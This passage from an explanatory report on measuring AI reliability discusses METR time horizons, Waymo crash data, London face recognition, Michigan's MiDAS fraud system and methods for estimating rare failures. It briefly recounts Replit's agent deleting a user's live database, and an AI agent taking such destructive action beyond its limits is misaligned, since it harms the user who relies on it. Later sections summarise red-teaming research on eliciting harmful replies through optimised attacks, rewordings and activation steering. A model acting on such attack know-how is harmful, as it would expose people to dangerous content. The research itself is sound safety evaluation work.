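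Caban recommends using Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well judges agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the scores decide whether a system goes into use. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but it makes sense to demand more agreement when more depends on the result. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban examined, 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share across the whole field may differ.

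### How long a task agents can complete

METR summarises an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs, then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent has an even chance. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

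Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From these, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds.

The 30-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, a company whose errors are costly needs to know what an agent can do at 99% or 99.9% reliability, as well as how fast it is improving.

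The 50% horizon has grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of them were long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

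Outside analysts have found further weaknesses in METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change their growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. If so, splitting a 25-minute job into shorter ones may do little to make an agent more reliable on each part.

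*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to measuring agents at fixed success rates because people also fail at long tasks. It proposes finding the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than a person. By that measure, task length doubles every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. This is a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to replace an employee with an agent. But it doesn't establish that either is reliable enough, and an agent that fails as often as people do may still make more damaging mistakes.

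METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents kept improving quickly but were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

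### Agents in everyday work

Agents do worse on companies' own work than the benchmark horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

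Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. Using scores on Epoch's index, Naam projects that the leading models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for internal work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

These ratios compare a projection with a reconstruction, and the companies' staff were not always using the leading models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since METR's have clear instructions and automatic grading, while an employee may give an agent a vague or impossible request. But agents in real use will get such requests. A company can estimate its own 80% horizon by having agents repeat a sample of its past jobs in a copy of its systems.

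### Objections to measuring reliability separately

One objection to the Princeton approach is that it would become redundant if agents were capable enough, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent and could always be fully confident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

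The argument about harder benchmarks is weak, because an airline's refund requests don't become harder whenever researchers publish a new test. On a fixed job, accuracy may well approach 100%, and at 99% the outcome consistency formula can't give less than 0.96. The argument about different failures is much stronger. An overall accuracy of 99% is far too low for an action with a break-even accuracy of 99.9%. The airline could still use the agent if the remaining errors all fell on one recognisable kind of request, but not if they could occur on any request.

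Another objection is that consistency is sometimes a fault. An agent that suggests product names should not produce the same list every time, and one that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would not. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can give consistency measures less weight or leave them out. This is reasonable, but it lets a vendor drop whichever measure makes its agent look bad, so a buyer should choose the weights before seeing the scores. The researchers also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

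They list the unreliability of AI judges as a limitation they have not fully solved, and they plan to develop safety measures that people have validated or that need no judge. Some rules can already be checked without a judge. For example, an ordinary program can compare each refund with the fare the customer paid, and it will not make arithmetic mistakes.

### More autonomy, stricter requirements

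Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. When a programmer reviews an assistant's code before using it, an inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular while still unreliable. When nobody reviews the output, each failure takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may therefore be a good assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial into normal use, but don't say what the minimums should be.

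The argument assumes that the reviewer catches the errors. If an agent acts wrongly in 10% of cases and the reviewer stops nine in ten of these, errors get through in 1% of cases. The same share gets through with a better agent that is wrong in only 2% of cases if the reviewer grows careless and stops only half. A company that relies on review therefore has to test the agent and the reviewer together.

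Autonomy also varies from one action to the next. Lemkin was exchanging messages with Replit's assistant, so it appeared to be assisting him, but the deletion took effect before he could review it. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate its agent's development databases from live ones. Lemkin restored his data.

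## What the records of deployed systems show

The operating record of a deployed system covers real users and real conditions, which no test fully reproduces, but it contains only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. Jason Lemkin noticed at once that his database was gone and said so publicly, and crashes of driverless cars are hard to miss. Many other errors are never seen by anyone who would recognise them. Police who use face recognition learn about most false alerts but hardly ever about misses. A computer system can produce false accusations of fraud for years before anyone counts its mistakes.

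### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars. It reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Based on its rates, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 instead of 58.

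Kalra and Paddock estimated that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 161 million miles to prove that they have a lower injury rate. Waymo has driven much further and reports a difference much larger than 20%, so chance can't explain the result. The main uncertainty is the rate for human drivers, because nobody records all their crashes or all the miles they drive.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. They then raise the injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

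The correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by almost half, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Location matters more than the correction, as Waymo's figures for each area show.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
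| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%, which is still large. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on whether Waymo has estimated the human rate in San Francisco correctly.

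The unit of comparison can also mislead. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but a careful driver in a new car is a harder standard to beat. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles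 they drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because its traffic counts are annual averages.

### Outside checks on Waymo's figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute evidently counted a different set of crashes, so its 68% and Waymo's 82% don't measure the same thing, but both reductions are large. Austin was an exception, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own injury figures for Austin are among its best.

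Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Waymo accepts that no perfect comparison exists. It reports even slight contact, whereas people leave many small crashes unreported, which makes Waymo look worse. Underreporting matters much less for crashes that deploy an airbag, and Waymo also has 82% fewer of those than the human benchmark. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is fair for those roads but is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

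The comparison leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. The Verge's 2026 article on Waymo's crash data describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Federal rules require companies to report collisions, so delays like this rarely appear in the data, even if one led to a death.

### What the mileage supports on deaths

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock derived from the rule of three, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo was not to blame, but both its analysis and its human benchmark include crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

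Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet ten times safer would average 0.3, so a single death would be unsurprising for either. The human rate also covers all American roads, including country roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city streets.

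The figures for serious injuries are stronger indirect evidence. Even if Waymo's three serious crashes were unusually few by chance, and the long-run expected number were nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Cars that avoid so many serious crashes probably avoid many fatal ones too. Waymo has also reconstructed in simulation fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only the ways in which people cause deaths, and software may cause deaths in other ways.

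The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Fortune that constant changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers often group different versions of a safety technology together.

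This matters more for deaths than for injuries. Waymo had driven a little over 220 million miles by March 2026 and added roughly 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over those 50 million miles, which is plenty for checking whether the latest software has become worse. But 50 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

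Reimer adds that remote staff help cars that encounter problems, so the safety record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff. If Waymo assigned more cars to each employee, the miles already driven would be weaker evidence of the service's safety, even if the software stayed the same.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that its software may either have failed to recognise the construction zones or have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all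 of them had the defect.

By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software in every car capable of driverless operation, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo had made another software change on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Sataua reports that three cars entered closed lanes near Burlingame on 5 November, which may be the same event as the one on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

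On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall before filing it.

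These incidents don't contradict Waymo's 82% figure. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, so the incidents don't add to the count of injury crashes. They also happened on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes because its cars have driven too few miles there. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets can't establish how the cars behave near cones on a freeway.

Even if the comparison had included freeways, a dangerous fault could have barely changed the average. Eleven entries in 40 days come to about 100 a year. If one entry in 100 killed a road worker, the fault would cause about one death a year. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo's rates imply about 40 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have. Adding the worker's death would lower the reduction in serious crashes only from about 95% to just under 93%.

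The fault was also common to the whole fleet. A human driver who misjudges a closure makes one mistake, but thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake when they meet the same arrangement of cones. On most days none of them does, so the fault adds little to the average until many cars meet the wrong conditions at once, as the seven did in May.

California's decision fits this evidence well. It took the cars off the roads where the fault occurred and left them on city streets, where their record is good. The drawback is that some passengers will travel by freeway with a human driver instead, and Waymo may be safer there too. But there were too few freeway miles to show that, and the people at risk included construction workers who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

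Repeated faults also show whether a company's corrections work. The federal agency is investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over cars that passed stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo released a software update meant to prevent them, a problem that steadily improving average crash rates would not reveal.

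### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use cameras to search crowds for people on a watchlist. Software scores how closely each passing face matches the pictures on the list and sends an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. An officer then compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If the software has matched the wrong person, a conversation or an identity document will usually reveal the mistake. If it misses someone on the watchlist, it sends no alert, so the police don't know that the person was there.

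The Met's annual report on live facial recognition, for the year to September 2025, records 3,147,436 faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false. The Met gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the share of all scanned faces that produced a false alert. The share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) matters more to someone an officer stops, and it was 2,067 out of 2,077, or 99.5%.

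This is remarkable for such a low base rate. The sensitivity has to come from a test, because the Met's operations can't reveal it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reported a trial in which volunteers whose pictures were on the watchlist walked past the cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of them. With 10,000 pictures on the list, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. If the Met's system also caught 89%, about 2,320 people on its watchlists passed the cameras, or 0.074% of all faces. With the laboratory's false alert rate, the positive predictive value would be

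$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.00074}{0.89 \times 0.00074 + \frac{1}{6{,}000} \times 0.99926} \approx 80\%$$

About one alert in five would be false. The Met did much better, with only one false alert for every 315,000 faces. It uses a stricter threshold of 0.64, which probably explains most of the difference. The true sensitivity on the street is probably below 89%, because a stricter threshold misses more people and wanted people may wear hats, look away or have only an old photograph on the list.

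The table shows how the positive predictive value would change with the base rate, if sensitivity stayed at 89%.

| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | With one false alert per 6,000 faces | With one per 315,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 22% |

The Met's 99.5% therefore applies to the places and watchlists it chose. If it put cameras in every railway station and hardly any passengers were on the list, most alerts could be false even with the same software. A shorter watchlist would reduce the number of false alerts, because each face would have fewer pictures to match by mistake.

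Eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people. The Met described the demographic imbalances as not statistically significant, but testing that requires the ethnic mix of everyone who passed the cameras, which the Met doesn't record. Even if 40% of those people were black, well above the share in London as a whole, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. This could happen even if the software is just as accurate on black faces. If black people make up a large share of the watchlist, it contains more pictures that resemble black passers-by and could be wrongly matched to them.

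The harm of a false alert depends on what the officer does next. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, after a false match. They questioned him, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. In its tally, the Met would count a case like this the same as an alert that an officer dismissed at a glance.

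Misses matter less than false alerts in one respect, because without the cameras police would have overlooked most of the people the system misses. Measuring how well the system finds wanted people requires continuing to send volunteers past the cameras. The 962 arrests can't show that, or how many of those arrested would have been caught by other means.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared what people claiming unemployment benefits had reported with their employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer the system treated as suspicious, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

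Some of the mismatches arose because employers reported earnings by the quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits, the system would treat her as having earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, so her honest claim would look false. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended, and the system counted a failure to reply as evidence against them.

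The agency demanded the benefits back, added a fine of up to four times the amount and charged interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the agency began taking the money.

The agency's own review, completed in 2017, concluded that about 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong too. The agency reversed about 44,000 findings altogether. The automated findings had a positive predictive value of about 15%, roughly the same as the infection alarm in the earlier example, but MiDAS imposed penalties without a follow-up check like the blood test that the alarm prompts.

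The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled a different kind of case. Nearly half of the findings they touched were still wrong, so having a person somewhere in the process was not an adequate safeguard. A reversal didn't always mean that the accused person owed nothing, because someone could have been overpaid by mistake without committing fraud.

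While MiDAS was running, counting successful appeals would have greatly understated its error rate. Suppose the system makes 1,000 findings, 850 of them wrong, and only a tenth of the people wrongly accused appeal and win. The agency sees 85 reversals and might conclude that 8.5% of its findings are wrong. The other 765 wrong findings remain on record as fraud, and the money the agency collects from them looks like success.

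Checking a small random sample would have avoided this mistake. If investigators had properly checked 20 of the automated findings, they would have found about 17 errors on average, and the chance of finding fewer than ten was below 1 in 10,000. Deaths in driverless cars, by contrast, are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles are too few to measure their rate reliably. MiDAS failed so often that a few days' work could have exposed the problem, but nobody compared its output with a careful human investigation before it began to impose penalties.

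Correcting the errors took much longer. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, nearly two years after it began, and needed another two years to finish its review. It refunded about $21 million. People who had suffered further losses, such as bankruptcy, then had to establish in court that they could sue the state for damages. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2022, and that October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, nine years after MiDAS began.

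### Incident reports without a count of uses

For many AI systems, outsiders have only a list of incidents that someone noticed and reported, such as the database deletion at Replit, and no official review. To calculate a failure rate from that list, they would need to know how many times people used the system and what share of failures led to a report. Companies rarely publish usage figures, and usually nobody knows what share of failures was reported.

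Comparisons of incident reports over time are unreliable. If reports about an AI agent double from 50 to 100 in a year while its use quadruples, the rate of reported failures per use has halved. If a newspaper story prompts more users to come forward, reports may rise even though the agent hasn't changed. A popular product can also collect more reports than a more dangerous one that few people use. An empty list is the weakest evidence, since it may mean that a system is safe, that hardly anyone uses it, or that the people it harmed don't know what happened.

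A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible, and so refute a claim that safeguards rule it out. It may also reveal the cause. The reports from Phoenix and the Bay Area identified construction zones as the problem without estimating how often cars had driven through them safely. When the same failure recurs after a correction, as it did in October, the correction was incomplete, however many times the system has been used.

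Incident counts can also give a minimum failure rate if total use has a known upper limit. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. If they kept up that pace in the autumn, they drove about 22 million miles during the 40 days when the 11 closed-lane incidents occurred. That is about one incident for every two million miles. Only some of those miles were on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile must have been higher. Unreported incidents would raise it further.

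## Estimating rare and extreme losses that tests have not shown

Operating records and tests contain only losses that have already happened. Suppose system A makes a $1 error once in 100 uses, and system B makes a $1,000 error once in 100,000 uses. Both lose an average of one cent per use. In a test of 10,000 uses, A makes about 100 errors, which gives a fair estimate of its average loss. B has a 90% chance of making no errors, in which case its estimated loss is zero. If B does make an error, its estimated loss is at least ten cents per use, ten times the true average.

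By the rule of three, a test of 10,000 uses with no errors rules out only error rates above about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, B would lose an average of 30 cents per use.

### Expected shortfall

Systems A and B have the same average loss, so even knowing the averages exactly would not distinguish them. Expected shortfall, the average loss in a given worst share of cases, can. Calculating it means ranking all uses by loss and averaging the losses in that share.

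| Worst share of uses | Expected shortfall, A | Expected shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

The share of worst uses has to be small enough to tell the two systems apart. At a share of 1 in 100 they look the same, because the worst 1,000 of 100,000 uses of B typically include one $1,000 loss and 999 uses with no loss.

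The measure also works for yearly totals. If a company has a million uses a year and errors are independent, each system loses an average of $10,000 a year. In the worst 1% of years, A loses about $10,300 on average and B about $19,400. A $15,000 reserve would safely cover A's losses, but B's would have about a 5% chance of exceeding it each year.

Expected shortfall is the right quantity to estimate, but estimating it still requires data on the losses that tests have not shown. If B completes its test without an error, its estimated shortfall is zero, whatever share of the worst cases is averaged.

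### Heavy-tailed losses

B's errors all cost the same, but in many uses the size of the loss varies enormously. Losses are heavy-tailed when their probability falls so slowly with size that very large losses still make up much of the average. Suppose 90% of an AI agent's errors cost $1, 9% cost $10, 0.9% cost $100, and so on up to a maximum of $10 million. The average loss is then $7.30, and each size contributes about 90 cents of it.

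Suppose a tester examines 1,000 of these errors. The sample will probably contain several losses of $100 and perhaps one of $1,000, but it has only about a 10% chance of containing anything larger. The sample average will usually be between $2 and $5. About nine samples in ten understate the true average, and the rest overstate it, sometimes enormously. The underestimates and overestimates balance out over many samples, but a company normally has only one sample to work from.

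The true average also depends on the largest possible loss. If the same pattern continued to $1 billion, the average would rise to $9.10, and with no maximum it would be infinite. A sample of 1,000 errors would look almost the same in all three cases.

### Extending the trend in the worst cases

Engineers often have to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from only a few decades of records. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to language models.

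The method requires a measure of how close each test case came to failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone sends the same request thousands of times, so each request has some probability *p* of producing a harmful reply. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer requests. A straight line means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. It might halve each time, for example.

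| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful reply among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests might never see a harmful reply. The trend would still imply that the most dangerous of 100,000 requests gets a harmful reply one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, they counted one fixed harmful sentence as the failure because they could calculate its probability without sampling replies.

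The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. That share was 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Many probabilities were so small that even a large miss made little practical difference.

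These are good results for a difficult problem, but the conditions were favourable. The small and large sets came from the same source, and the large sets were at most 1,000 times bigger. A developer who tests a model on 1,000 requests and expects a billion in use would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million, 1,000 times further than Jones and colleagues could check.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found much worse results on real chatbot users' prompts that the dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

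This can happen when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, even if it fits them well.

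Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In the attack experiment, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. But they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, and they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

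### Seeking out failures and reweighting them

A tester who can simulate a system doesn't have to wait for rare conditions to arise by chance. Waiting is slow because estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, however rare they are. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 1% takes 10 million simulated runs.

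Importance sampling is a shortcut. The tester makes dangerous conditions common in the simulation, counts the failures, and then gives each one a lower weight to correct for the change. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on 1 in 100,000 drives, and a driverless car crashes in 2% of those cases. The true rate is two crashes in 10 million drives. If the tester includes a sharp cut-in on half of 10,000 simulated drives, about 100 will end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, or (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/50,000. The estimate is

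$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000}}{10{,}000} = \frac{2}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

This is the right answer from 10,000 drives, whereas an ordinary simulation would need five million to see a single crash on average.

Gains in practice are usually smaller, because nobody knows in advance exactly which conditions are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a version that learns which conditions to favour as it runs. On a simulated highway, it was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. Its estimate of the accident rate depends on the researchers' model of how other drivers normally behave.

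The method fails badly if the simulation leaves out a cause. Suppose debris lies in the road on one drive in a million and causes a crash half the time. That adds five crashes in 10 million drives, more than the cut-ins cause, but a simulation without debris would still give an estimate of two. Running the simulation for longer would narrow the margin of error around that estimate without correcting it.

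In language models, the inputs that cause a rare output are hard to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on very small models and found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and that both did better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same problem for outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. For the rarest of these, the search often found no input that produced the output, so the estimate was zero.

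Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how serious underestimates are compared with overestimates. When the two counted about equally, a new method they introduced came first or tied for first on all three models. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A company worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the older method.

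Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests on a single attempt, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

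Small changes in wording also affected the risk. One request to another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, but the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19% chance. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who phrase the request differently. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which replies are harmful.

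Outsiders without that access can estimate how often a rare failure occurs by working in stages. Suppose the failure is an extremely long and expensive chatbot reply. The tester keeps the prompts that produced the longest 10% of replies, creates variations of them, discards any variation whose reply is shorter than the shortest reply kept, and again selects the longest 10%. After four selections, the remaining replies are so long that only 1 in 10,000 of the original prompts would produce them, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

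In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 prompts for an estimate. But they generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure, and the results varied greatly depending on which procedure they used. They present the figures as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in real use.

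### Stress tests

A company can also test for a disaster without estimating its probability. It chooses a loss it could not accept, works out what conditions might cause that loss, creates them in a simulator or a copy of its systems, and records what happens. Someone testing a database agent might give it contradictory instructions, a full disk and permission to delete, then see whether it destroys anything.

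Sometimes arithmetic is enough to estimate the size of an extreme loss. If every forecast behind Zillow's purchases in the third quarter of 2021 had been 10% too high, the company would have overpaid by about $375 million, based on that year's average sale price. Without knowing how likely that loss was, its directors could still have asked whether the company could survive it.

Adversarial tests remain necessary even for companies with huge amounts of realistic data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting unwanted behaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the method's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages,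 and it still relies on adversarial tests for rarer failures.

A stress test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. Waymo could have found the fault that later led its cars into closed freeway lanes by closing a lane with cones on a test track, but only if someone had thought to try that arrangement.

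### When errors coincide

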